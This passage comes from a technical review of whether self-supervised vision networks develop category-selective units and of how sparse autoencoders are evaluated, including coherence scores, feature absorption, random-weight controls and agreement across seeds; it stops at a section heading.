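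The results depend partly on the layer. In the second-to-last layer, the best units in both models scored above 0.70 for all 12 categories and also beat the scores for random sets of pictures. This is better evidence of real selectivity than the last layer's results, and the two models do not differ in how many categories pass.

The two models differed in their training pictures as well as their training objective, though Nalagatla and colleagues treat the objective as the only difference. The supervised model was trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures and DINOv2 on 142 million. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of labels from the effect of the pictures. It also has no rotation test, and random mixtures of these 768 numbers might score just as well as single units. No ReLU acts on the numbers one by one, so there is less reason than in AlexNet to expect single units to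 be special.

### ImageNet without its labels

ImageNet's labels determined which images it contains, so they still shape the collection when a network is trained without them. People built the dataset by searching the web for each noun on a list and discarding pictures that didn't show it, which left roughly 1,200 pictures for each of 1,000 classes. A network trained without the class names is therefore still trained on a collection in which butterflies are as common as cars.

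This matters because rare categories tend to be missed, as the ten distant points were in the K-means example. Evening out the classes gives many categories a larger share of the data than they would have in ordinary photographs, so the selection of images provides some of the information that labels would.

The selection of images can't explain everything that Prince and colleagues found. ImageNet has no class for faces or written words, and its makers did not try to balance how often either appears. Faces and words appear in the background of pictures from other classes, such as seat belts and book jackets, yet the network developed units for both. The selection also gives the network no information about which pictures belong together. Contrastive learning treats photographs of two different cats as a non-matching pair, so training pushes them apart just as it pushes apart a cat and a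 lorry. If a cat unit forms anyway, it must be because the network represents cats similarly and training preserves some of that similarity.

The training images seem to affect which units form. Prince and colleagues suggest that their network has few body units because ImageNet lacks variety in poses and social scenes. They also tested a network trained only on faces, labelled by identity. It predicted the responses of the brain's face area less well than the contrastive network's face units did (a correlation of 0.32 against 0.58). Learning to tell faces from other things may therefore matter more for face units than seeing many faces. But the face-only network had also learned from labels, and the test used photographs of all kinds, most of them unlike anything it had seen.

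DINOv2's training set is much larger, but it isn't a random sample of the web either. Its makers started with collections that people had already sorted, including ImageNet, and searched a large pool of web pictures for close matches. Testing DINOv2 on ImageNet categories, as Nalagatla and colleagues did, therefore favours it to some extent, because those categories helped determine which pictures it was trained on, even though the loss used no labels.

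### Crops and centred objects

Framing matters because crop-matching assumes that two crops of a picture show the same thing. If each crop is half as wide and half as high as the picture, it always contains the exact centre, so a small object there appears in both crops. A small object a tenth of the way in from the left edge and a tenth of the way down from the top appears in only 4% of random crops of this size. Both crops contain it in 0.16% of pairs, and exactly one contains it in 7.7%.

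When both crops show the object, training favours units that respond to it. When only one does, the network is trained to give similar outputs with and without the object, which favours ignoring it or using it as a sign of its surroundings. For the object near the corner, crops are 48 times as likely to show it in only one of the pair as in both. A network trained on pictures of whole rooms might therefore be more likely to develop a unit for kitchens than one for cups.

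Consistent with this, *Position* (Lao, 2026) reports that the DINO models' accuracy on ImageNet rises with more training data when the added pictures centre on one object, and falls when they are more generic. Lao attributes the fall to a mismatch between the training task and the pictures. But ImageNet's pictures also centre on one object, so a model trained on cluttered scenes is at a disadvantage in the test as well. The accuracy is measured from a whole layer, so it doesn't show what happened to single units.

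In *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain*, Zheng, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) trained contrastive networks on Ecoset, an image collection chosen to reflect what matters in people's daily lives. They summarised each network's responses as a small number of components, which are patterns across many units. Three components tracked places, faces and food, and their strength correlated at 0.4 to 0.5 with people's ratings of how prominent each category was in a picture.

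Training the network on greyscale images largely preserved the components for faces and places, but not the one for food. Training it on objects cut out from their backgrounds produced none of the three robustly, although the network categorised images about as well as it did after training on the original images.

The cut-outs did not give the clearest components, so isolating the object may not be enough to produce selectivity. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the full scene may be important. This is almost true by definition for places, which consist largely of background, but it is less obvious for faces and food. Another possible explanation is that the test images were unfamiliar to the network trained on cut-outs. If the team found the components by showing every network natural photographs, this network was the only one that had never seen a background. Testing it on cut-outs as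 well would show whether this mattered. The components are also not single units, so the network could have formed a few selective units without producing a selective component.

### Is unlabelled data still supervised?

Lao argues that training without labels still involves human supervision. People decide what to photograph, center it in the frame, and choose which pictures to publish and collect. A web search for tigers returns mostly standard poses, and a search for cups returns many with the handle on the right. Designers of a training task add more supervision when they choose which changes to an image the network should ignore. Flipping a picture left to right is harmless for most objects but can change the meaning of a road sign.

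By the same argument, if a cat unit forms in a network trained on well-framed pictures of single animals, it may be partly due to how people took and chose those pictures, and not only to the learning method. Lao makes the same point about later systems that start from a model such as DINO and appear to discover objects by themselves. Their ability may come from the earlier model and the pictures it was trained on.

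One objection is that every learning system depends on human choices, so the argument leaves no real difference between supervised and unsupervised learning. Another is that using regularities in nearly all the pictures people take is fine. Lao accepts that such assumptions are unavoidable and often useful, and asks only that researchers state them. Lao also acknowledges that some useful structure, such as the geometry of a scene or the way an object's parts move together, doesn't come from human preferences.

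Calling all of this supervision blurs the difference between labeling photographs and framing or selecting them. Labels identify different photographs as showing the same kind of thing. Framing indicates that a photograph has a subject, and selection makes some subjects more common, but the network still has to link one cat to another itself. Still, Lao is right that "no labels" describes the loss and not the data, and that a result from ImageNet may not hold for pictures nobody selected. The 2012 experiment on random patches of YouTube thumbnails is some evidence that face units can form with little help from framing, though even there people had chosen what to film.

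Video from head cameras worn by infants is a stronger test, because no photographer composes the pictures. The SAYCam collection contains video from three children, recorded for about two hours a week from age 6 to 32 months. In 2020 Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained networks on it without labels. In their most successful task, they cut the video into short segments and trained the network to identify which segment a frame came from. A simple classifier that used the network's activations could then identify many everyday objects. In 2024 Orhan and Lake trained newer models on 200 hours of video from one child, and the best averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet.

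So self-supervised networks can learn a lot about objects from pictures that nobody framed or sorted. The remaining gap doesn't measure how much selecting the pictures helps, because 200 hours of one child's life contain far fewer different things than ImageNet does. These tests also use the output of a whole layer, which may identify a cup even if no single unit is selective for cups. The segment task might favour units for places over units for objects, since the room often stays the same throughout a segment while the objects in view change. Prince and colleagues propose a cleaner experiment that keeps the network and training task fixed and changes only the pictures, for example by using head-camera video or a version of ImageNet with every face blurred.

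## Do sparse autoencoders produce more selective units?

In a vision transformer such as DINOv2, which doesn't apply a ReLU to each summary unit, a category might correspond to a mixture of units rather than a single unit. Sparse autoencoders search for such mixtures and give each its own unit. The pictures that activate a new unit seem to have more in common than those that activate an original one, but the best-known figures exaggerate the difference, and a new unit can miss many members of the category it appears to represent.

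### A second round of learning

A sparse autoencoder learns from a model that has already finished training. Researchers run many pictures through the model and record the activations in one layer, so that each picture becomes a list of $d$ numbers, $v$. An encoder converts this list into the activations of a new set of units, $a$, and a decoder rebuilds the list from them:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^\top a+b$$

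In the simplest version, training adjusts the weights and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |a_j|$$

A sparse autoencoder applies the sparse coding objective to a model's activations instead of to pictures. The encoder computes each unit's activation in one step, whereas sparse coding has to search for the best activations for every new input.

A sparse autoencoder could undo the rotation of the face and wheel units, because its sparsity penalty favours giving each object its own new unit. If the layer represents more features than it has units, as in superposition, the autoencoder also needs more units than the layer.

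Many recent versions replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ highest activations for each picture and sets the rest to zero. A variant called BatchTopK limits the average number of active units per picture across a batch, so a complicated picture can use more units than a simple one. The expansion factor is the number of new units divided by $d$. With a factor of 64, a layer of 1,024 units gets 65,536 new ones, of which perhaps 20 are active for a typical picture.

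This second round of training uses no labels, but it can only reorganise what the model has already learned. Much of the work on vision uses CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with their captions. Captions often name what is in the picture, so a parrot unit found in CLIP is weaker evidence about learning without labels than one found in DINO.

### Scoring a unit by how alike its pictures are

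Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's activations for ImageNet pictures. As examples, they show a CLIP unit for which the pictures that activate it most strongly include both mobile phones and rulers, and an autoencoder unit for which those pictures all show parrots.

To compare units without using labels, they devised the MonoSemanticity score. A separate vision model, usually DINOv2, converts each test picture into a list of numbers, and the similarity $s_{nm}$ of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With $\tilde a_n$ for the rescaled activation for picture $n$, the score is a weighted average of the similarities:

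$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

The formula in the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. The team can't have calculated the results this way. If a unit is active for 1% of the pictures, only one pair in 10,000 has any weight, so dividing by the number of pairs would give a score of at most 0.0001. The reported scores go up to 1.00, which fits the weighted average in the published version.

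The team checked the score against people's judgement. For each of 1,000 pairs of units, three online workers saw the 16 pictures that most activated each unit and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score for 56.6% of pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1, and for every pair whose scores differed by more than 0.8. Overall agreement was 82.8% with differences of all sizes treated as equally common, but small differences are more common in practice. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.19, as reported for one of the sparse autoencoders, agreement on randomly chosen pairs would be roughly 70%.

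### The best unit and the average unit

Across five CLIP layers and two types of sparse autoencoder, the highest score for any new unit was between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the expansion factor. No original unit scored above 0.01. The paper's main results include this comparison, and the preprint's appendix adds the average and lowest scores. The table shows these scores for CLIP's last layer.

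| Units | Number of units | Lowest score | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expansion factor 1 | 768 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Expansion factor 4 | 3,072 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Expansion factor 16 | 12,288 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Expansion factor 64 | 49,152 | −0.12 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

(These are Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which have to rebuild the list several times, using a small group of units at first and then larger groups that contain it.)

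Wide sparse autoencoders have an advantage on the highest score because they have more units. At an expansion factor of 64, the highest score is 1.00 in every layer tested, yet the average in the table is lower than at a factor of 1. Wide sparse autoencoders also have many units that are rarely active. With 49,152 units and about 22 active per picture, the average unit is active for about 23 of the 50,000 test pictures, and some must be active for far fewer. If a unit is active for two pictures, its score is their similarity, so two nearly identical photographs would give it 1.00. Having so few pictures per unit would also explain why the lowest scores fall below zero as the number of units grows.

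Stricter sparsity also raises the average score, but the decoder then recovers less of the variation in CLIP's activations. With one active unit per picture, the average score was 0.37 and the decoder recovered 31% of the variation. With 50 active units, the average was 0.07 and the decoder recovered 75%.

### Why the original units all score 0.01

The scores of the original units are suspiciously uniform. In the last layer they average 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. If the score measured how selective these units are, we would expect some to score noticeably better than others.

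The likely explanation is the rescaling. An original CLIP unit can have positive or negative activations, so rescaling puts its activation for an ordinary picture near the middle of the range instead of at 0. Nearly every pair of pictures then gets a substantial weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of two random pictures.

For example, suppose 1% of pictures show parrots, any two parrot pictures have a similarity of 1, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. One unit has an activation of 1 for parrots and 0 for everything else. A second unit has an activation of 1 for parrots and 0.5 for everything else, except for one picture where its activation is 0. Both units separate parrots from the rest perfectly, but the score is 1 for the first unit and about 0.0004 for the second.

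So the gap between 0.01 and 0.57 or more can't show how much a sparse autoencoder improves selectivity. The same problem affects Pach and colleagues' finding that, with equal numbers of units, about 90% of the new units scored higher than the original ones. A fairer comparison would set all but each original unit's highest activations to zero, so that the original units are active for as many pictures as the new ones. The human study could have provided some of this evidence, because it included original units and compared only top pictures, but its results are grouped by difference in score, not by kind of unit.

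### Does the score depend on the model that judges similarity?

The score also depends on which vision model is used to compare the pictures. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average similarity of two pictures was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another model that connects pictures with text) and 0.07 in DINOv3. In CLIP, even unrelated pictures therefore count as fairly similar. For the same units, MonoSemanticity scores were highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

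The results from CLIP's last layer show the same effect. With DINOv2 as the judge, the original units average 0.01 and the new units at an expansion factor of 4 average 0.23. With a smaller CLIP model as the judge, the averages are 0.48 and 0.62. A simple correction is to measure each gain as a share of the gap between the original units' average and a perfect score of 1. That share is 22% with DINOv2 and 27% with the smaller CLIP model, so most of the disagreement comes from the different starting points.

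Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that doesn't need a separate model. They describe each picture by the set of sparse autoencoder units that are active for it, counting a unit as active if it exceeds its average activation in training. If $B_n$ is the set for picture $n$, the similarity of two pictures is

$$\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|}$$

A unit's score is the average similarity of the pictures that activate it. The idea is that pictures that activate a unit for birds' wings will also tend to activate units for beaks and feathers, while pictures that activate a polysemantic unit will have less in common.

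This removes one bias but adds others. A unit that responds reliably to the colour red could get a low score, because red things appear in many different settings. The score also depends on how many units are active. Any two pictures that activate a unit share at least that unit, so with a limit of ten active units per picture their similarity is at least 1/19, or 0.053. With a limit of 64, the minimum is 1/127, or 0.008. This difference may explain some of the higher scores that Filus and Pokuciński found under the stricter top-k limit.

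### Results from models trained without captions

The two scores agree best for DINOv3, which learned without labels or captions. Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 sparse autoencoders on its activations, using 100 classes of ImageNet pictures and varying the width and sparsity. In 16 of the 18, the correlation between the two scores across individual units was above 0.75. For CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

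The scores still rank some units differently. One DINOv3 unit responded to islands and musical instruments, and another to animals, textures, boats and food. The overlap score was 0.12 for the first unit and 0.05 for the second, which seems the right order because the second responded to a more varied mixture. The MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3 for both but ranked the second unit higher.

The researchers also tested whether the scores predict how much a classifier depends on single units. They trained a linear classifier on each sparse autoencoder's activations, then removed the unit with the largest weight for a class. Accuracy on that class tended to fall further when the sparse autoencoder's average score was higher. Across the 18 trained on DINOv3, the correlation was 0.84 for the overlap score and 0.88 for the MonoSemanticity score. However, these sparse autoencoders had different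 limits on the number of active units. A stricter limit could raise the scores and make the classifier more dependent on each unit, so the correlations don't show that more coherent units caused the larger drops in accuracy.

The sparse autoencoders' units kept most of the information about the classes. A linear classifier reached 93.1% accuracy with DINOv3's original activations and between 89.8% and 92.4% with the autoencoders' activations.

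Pach and colleagues also tested WebSSL, a model trained to fill in hidden patches of pictures, without captions. The highest score rose from 0.01 for its original units to 0.79 with a sparse autoencoder at an expansion factor of 1, and 0.92 at 4. CLIP's highest scores were 0.82 and 0.89 at the same expansion factors. The comparison with the original units has the flaw described above, but the similar results for WebSSL and CLIP suggest that a sparse autoencoder can find some very coherent units even in a model trained without captions.

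In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) matched sparse autoencoder units to small regions of eight people's visual cortex, using responses to the same photographs. For each region, they took the most similar unit from any layer. The average similarity was 0.22 for DINOv2, 0.23 for CLIP and 0.21 for a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, so labels seem to make little difference. Luck can't explain these figures, because the best match among about 150,000 noise units, compared over 9,000 photographs, would typically be only about 0.05.

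Mao and colleagues also looked at the CLIP units that best matched the brain areas for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food. The five pictures that most activated each unit showed the expected category, but five pictures are very weak evidence of selectivity. The experiment also compares different models, rather than a model's original units with its new ones.

### Members that a unit misses

Both coherence scores use only the pictures that activate a unit. A parrot unit that doesn't activate for nine out of ten parrot pictures can still get a perfect score.

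The number of pictures that activate a unit limits its hit rate. At an expansion factor of 64, the average unit in CLIP's last layer is active for about 23 test pictures. Each ImageNet class has 50, so a unit active for 23 pictures can't have a hit rate above 46% for any class. For dogs in general, with more than 5,000 test pictures, its hit rate would be below 0.5%. Such a unit might have excellent precision for one kind of dog in one pose, but it couldn't be a good detector of dogs in general.

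In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder units for the language model Gemma 2 2B miss members of their categories. For each unit, they collected 15 short texts that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more of the same kind. A unit's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. If the original texts were about watermelons, the test would measure how often the unit responds to new texts about watermelons.

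The sample contained 2,061 units from a sparse autoencoder with about a million, and most responded reliably to new texts. Of the 1,347 units whose automatic descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to no more than half of the new texts, including 23 (2%) that responded to no more than a fifth. A clear description therefore doesn't guarantee a high hit rate, but most of the clearly described units in this sample were reliable.

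A text could fail to activate its unit because GPT-4.1-mini had written a poor example. To check, annotators judged 62 texts that had failed and others that had activated their unit, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the unit's real examples, compared with 83% of the others. Most of the failures therefore seem to be cases where the unit did not respond to a good example.

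Average sensitivity also fell as the number of units grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 in sparse autoencoders with 65,000 units to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of sparse autoencoder, including the Matryoshka type. Allowing more units to be active at once raised average sensitivity.

These figures probably overstate how well a typical unit does. The test excluded units that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the researchers shortened their examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the units in the widest sparse autoencoders. Ten of the 15 examples also came from a unit's highest activations, so the new texts resembled the cases it responds to most strongly. Sensitivity also doesn't measure how often a unit responds to members of a category chosen in advance, so a unit that responds only to golden retrievers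 could have a sensitivity of 1 while missing every other dog.

### Feature absorption

Some misses follow directly from the reward for sparsity. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit that seems to detect words starting with S, in a sparse autoencoder for the same language model. The unit responds to most such words but not to "short", which instead activates another unit that responds to the word in its various spellings.

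The unit for "short" also supplies the information that the word starts with S. Switching this unit off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but it had no significant effect if the researchers had already removed the part of the unit's output that represents "starts with S". They call this feature absorption, because the specific unit has absorbed part of the general "starts with S" unit.

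Sparsity encourages absorption whenever one feature always comes with another. Suppose two perpendicular directions of length 1 represent "starts with S" and "short". If each has its own unit, the word "short" needs two activations of 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the unit for "short" instead points along the sum of the two directions, which has length $\sqrt2$, a single activation of 1.41 reconstructs the word perfectly and the penalty is $1.41\lambda$. Under a top-k rule, the word uses one of the k active units instead of two.

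Chanin and colleagues showed the effect in a small experiment with four artificial features and four units. When the features occurred independently, the sparse autoencoder learned one unit for each. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1, present in 5% of examples, occurred only with feature 0, present in 25%. The unit for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present. Its precision was still 100%, but its hit rate fell to 80%, because it missed 5 of every 25 examples with feature 0.

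They report absorption in every language-model sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other groups. None of the first-letter units they examined in Gemma's sparse autoencoders performed as well, on average, as a linear classifier trained with labels on the original activations. First-letter units tended to have high precision and a low hit rate in sparse autoencoders with few active units, and low precision and a high hit rate in those with many.

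Photographs contain the same kind of hierarchy, since every golden retriever is a dog and every dog is an animal. A vision unit for dogs could therefore fail to respond to a breed that has its own unit. Its coherence score would hardly fall, and might even rise, because the remaining dogs could be more alike. The rates measured in language models may not apply to vision, but researchers can look for the problem in the same way, by finding the labelled dogs that the unit misses and checking whether the same few breed units are active for them. If so, combining those units with the dog unit should raise the hit rate considerably, and the sparse autoencoder would represent dogs well even though no single unit did.

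## Do sparse autoencoder units reflect the model or the method?

A sparse autoencoder produces units from whatever activations it receives. A unit that responds only to parrots might correspond to something the model uses, or it might be one piece of an arbitrary division of the model's activations. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by training sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, freezing parts of them at random values, training them on activations from untrained models, and repeating the training with different random starting weights. Nearly all of these experiments use language models. They suggest that sparse autoencoders do learn something about trained models, but that the usual scores detect this poorly and many individual units depend on the random starting weights.

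### Three meanings of "real"

Some of the disagreement comes from using "real" in different ways:

- A unit is real in the data if the inputs that activate it share a property, whether or not the model makes any use of that property.
- It is real in the model if the model's later layers use what the unit represents.
- It is repeatable if a second sparse autoencoder, trained from different random weights, has nearly the same unit.

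*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the research group Apollo Research, gives examples where a model's activations contain structure that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model takes in pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but computes its output as if the two numbers were unrelated. The curve still shows up in the activations, because the model computes them from the inputs. A sparse autoencoder could devote many units to short stretches of the curve, and those units would reflect the structure of the data rather than how the model computes its output.

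In another example, a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and later layers use the colour and the shape separately. Sparsity favours a sparse autoencoder with one unit for each combination, because each object then activates one unit instead of the two it would activate if colours and shapes had separate units. Every training run might produce the same four perfectly selective units, but none would match the features that later layers use.

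### A test with a known answer

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. Every example is a sum

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features are present at a time. The team gave each sparse autoencoder 3,200 units and set it to keep about 20 active, so it had the right numbers from the start, which nobody knows for a real model.

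A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one unit's decoder direction was above 0.8. A match this close would not arise by chance, because the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.34.

When all the features were equally common, a sparse autoencoder with the TopK rule recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. Matryoshka and JumpReLU, a design that learns a separate threshold for each unit, also recovered almost none. Yet these three designs still reconstructed about 67% of the variance in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success is a little surprising, because the true number of features varied from example to example (with a standard deviation of about 4.5), so a fixed limit of 20 was usually slightly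 wrong.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The feature frequencies help explain how a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct so much of the variance while recovering so few features. The most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%, so an autoencoder can reconstruct most of a typical example without having a unit for most of the features. K-means ignored the ten distant points for much the same reason. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a unit for a rare category. It also means that most units in the three weaker designs presumably matched no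 true feature.

The features in this test occur independently, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder, and they ran the same designs on a second artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active units, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest unit was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. Both tests assume that activations are sums of separate directions. If real activations have some other structure, such as the curve in the Apollo example, there may be no list of true features to recover.

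### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with restricted ones that could learn less. Most of the results come from a layer of Gemma 2 2B with 2,304 units, which the sparse autoencoders expanded to 73,728. A unit's decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction. The team restricted the encoder or the decoder in three ways:

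- With a frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns freely.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights keep their random values, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

According to the team's summary, the restricted versions scored almost the same as the fully trained sparse autoencoder. They scored 0.87 for interpretability (against 0.90 for the fully trained version), 0.69 for sparse probing (against 0.72) and 0.73 for causal editing (against 0.72). If these usual scores measured what a sparse autoencoder had learned, the restricted versions should have done much worse.

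The interpretability score is a language model's accuracy at detection, a test of a unit's written description. Sparse probing takes the single unit that best matches a concept, such as a positive review, and measures how accurately it predicts that concept. Guessing would give 0.5 on both measures. Causal editing changes the units' activations so that the model's output places Paris in Japan, for example, but still gives French as the language spoken there. Its score averages success at making the change and success at leaving other facts alone.

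In these near ties, the baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder. The main text of the paper gives the soft-frozen interpretability score as 0.88. The table shows the other scores for BatchTopK with about 160 active units.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
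| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version does as well as full training on every measure. Across three layers of two language models, with three runs of each version, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The restricted versions are therefore better described as close to full training than as matching it.

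The editing test is also quite insensitive in places. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would fail completely at the change and succeed completely at leaving other facts alone. In a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and was no better than guessing at probing, but scored 0.49 on editing. The fully trained version scored 0.53, also close to 0.5, so we can learn very little about either of them from their near tie in that layer.

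### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random starting direction, the unit's final direction can be

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely. If it points $u$ at a feature that is at right angles to $r$, the unit's cosine with the feature is 0.6. For two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 0.02.

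Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature almost certainly lies outside the region that the soft-frozen directions can reach, but this rules out only a close match. A cosine of 0.6 may be enough for a unit to be useful, especially when other active units can cancel some of the random part.

The team also tried stricter limits. A minimum cosine of 0.95 reduces the largest possible cosine with such a feature to about 0.31. At that limit, the editing score was 0.68 and the probing score was 0.64. Freedom to move therefore doesn't explain most of the soft-frozen version's success on these two tests.

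The encoder matters more for selectivity, because it determines which inputs activate a unit. Both decoder baselines still train the encoder, so their results can't show that random units are selective. The relevant control is the frozen encoder, which was much less interpretable. Only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7, whereas the average score for the fully trained version was 0.90. A fixed random mixture of activations sometimes responds to something nameable, but much less often than a learned one does.

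### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model rather than the sparse autoencoder. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input and output.

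The interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in small models. As a control, the team fed a trained model fresh random numbers each time a token appeared, so the same word never had the same input twice. Scores then fell almost to chance. A random model can apparently give good scores as long as each word has a consistent input.

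The units found in models with random weights are simple. One such unit responded to the word "trainers" whether it meant tennis coaches, medical training equipment or running shoes. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained model had many units that responded to a variety of tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

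This fits an earlier experiment in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many units for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", but couldn't make much sense of the others. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the later result, one defender of sparse autoencoders points out that single-token units are the easiest to describe. A high average score may therefore mean only that many units are simple.

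Some of the structure was already in the inputs. Suppose an input is a mixture of a few sparse causes, $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists the causes and $D$ gives their directions. A layer with random weights $W$ then produces

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

which is a mixture of the same causes in new directions. A sparse autoencoder may be able to find them just as it could before. The formula leaves out nonlinearities, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that a random network with a ReLU can also make its inputs look sparser than they were. They don't know which effect matters more in transformers. They also say explicitly that sparse autoencoders may capture much more from a trained model than from a random one.

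In the terms above, the "trainers" unit is real in the data, but its selectivity does not come from anything the model learned. The face units in untrained vision networks arise similarly. A parrot unit is harder to explain this way, because parrots have no fixed pixel pattern comparable to a token. But an untrained copy of the model would still be a necessary control.

### Do other runs find the same units?

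Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M. Each had about 33,000 units. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired the units of one autoencoder one to one with those of the other to maximise total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A unit counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

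By this standard, 42% of the units were shared. The figure was 30% for sparse autoencoders with 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine sparse autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the units in each appeared in none of the others. The overlap was smaller for larger sparse autoencoders and increased with longer training.

Some units that appeared in only one run still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its partner in the other run, with a cosine of 0.10, was described as responding to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who uses only one seed may therefore miss interpretable units that would appear with another.

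An overlap of 30% or 42% is still far more than random directions would give, since two frozen decoders with different seeds would have almost none. Even soft-frozen units that moved as far as allowed towards the same feature would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other ($0.6\times0.6$). Agreement between seeds therefore distinguishes learned directions from nearly random ones much more clearly than the comparisons above, which were near ties.

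*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports 96 runs on a layer of GPT-2, an older language model, with 16,384 units per run. The comparison used only decoder directions, again with a cutoff of 0.7. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, probably in part because the sparse autoencoders were smaller and the encoder weights didn't have to match.

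They also compared designs with similar numbers of active units:

| Design | Active units | Explained variance | Units found in at least 95% of other runs | Units found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.7% |

Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with ReLU than with TopK. But repeatability is a poor guide to whether a design recovers the true features. TopK and BatchTopK are equally repeatable here, although TopK recovered about five times as many features in Korznikov and colleagues' realistic artificial data. JumpReLU is more repeatable than TopK but recovered far fewer features in that data.

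Repeatability helps distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of repeatable units fell sharply, but descriptions of the units could still score highly. This is the best answer so far to the problem Heap and colleagues raised, though the evidence comes from one small model.

### More data

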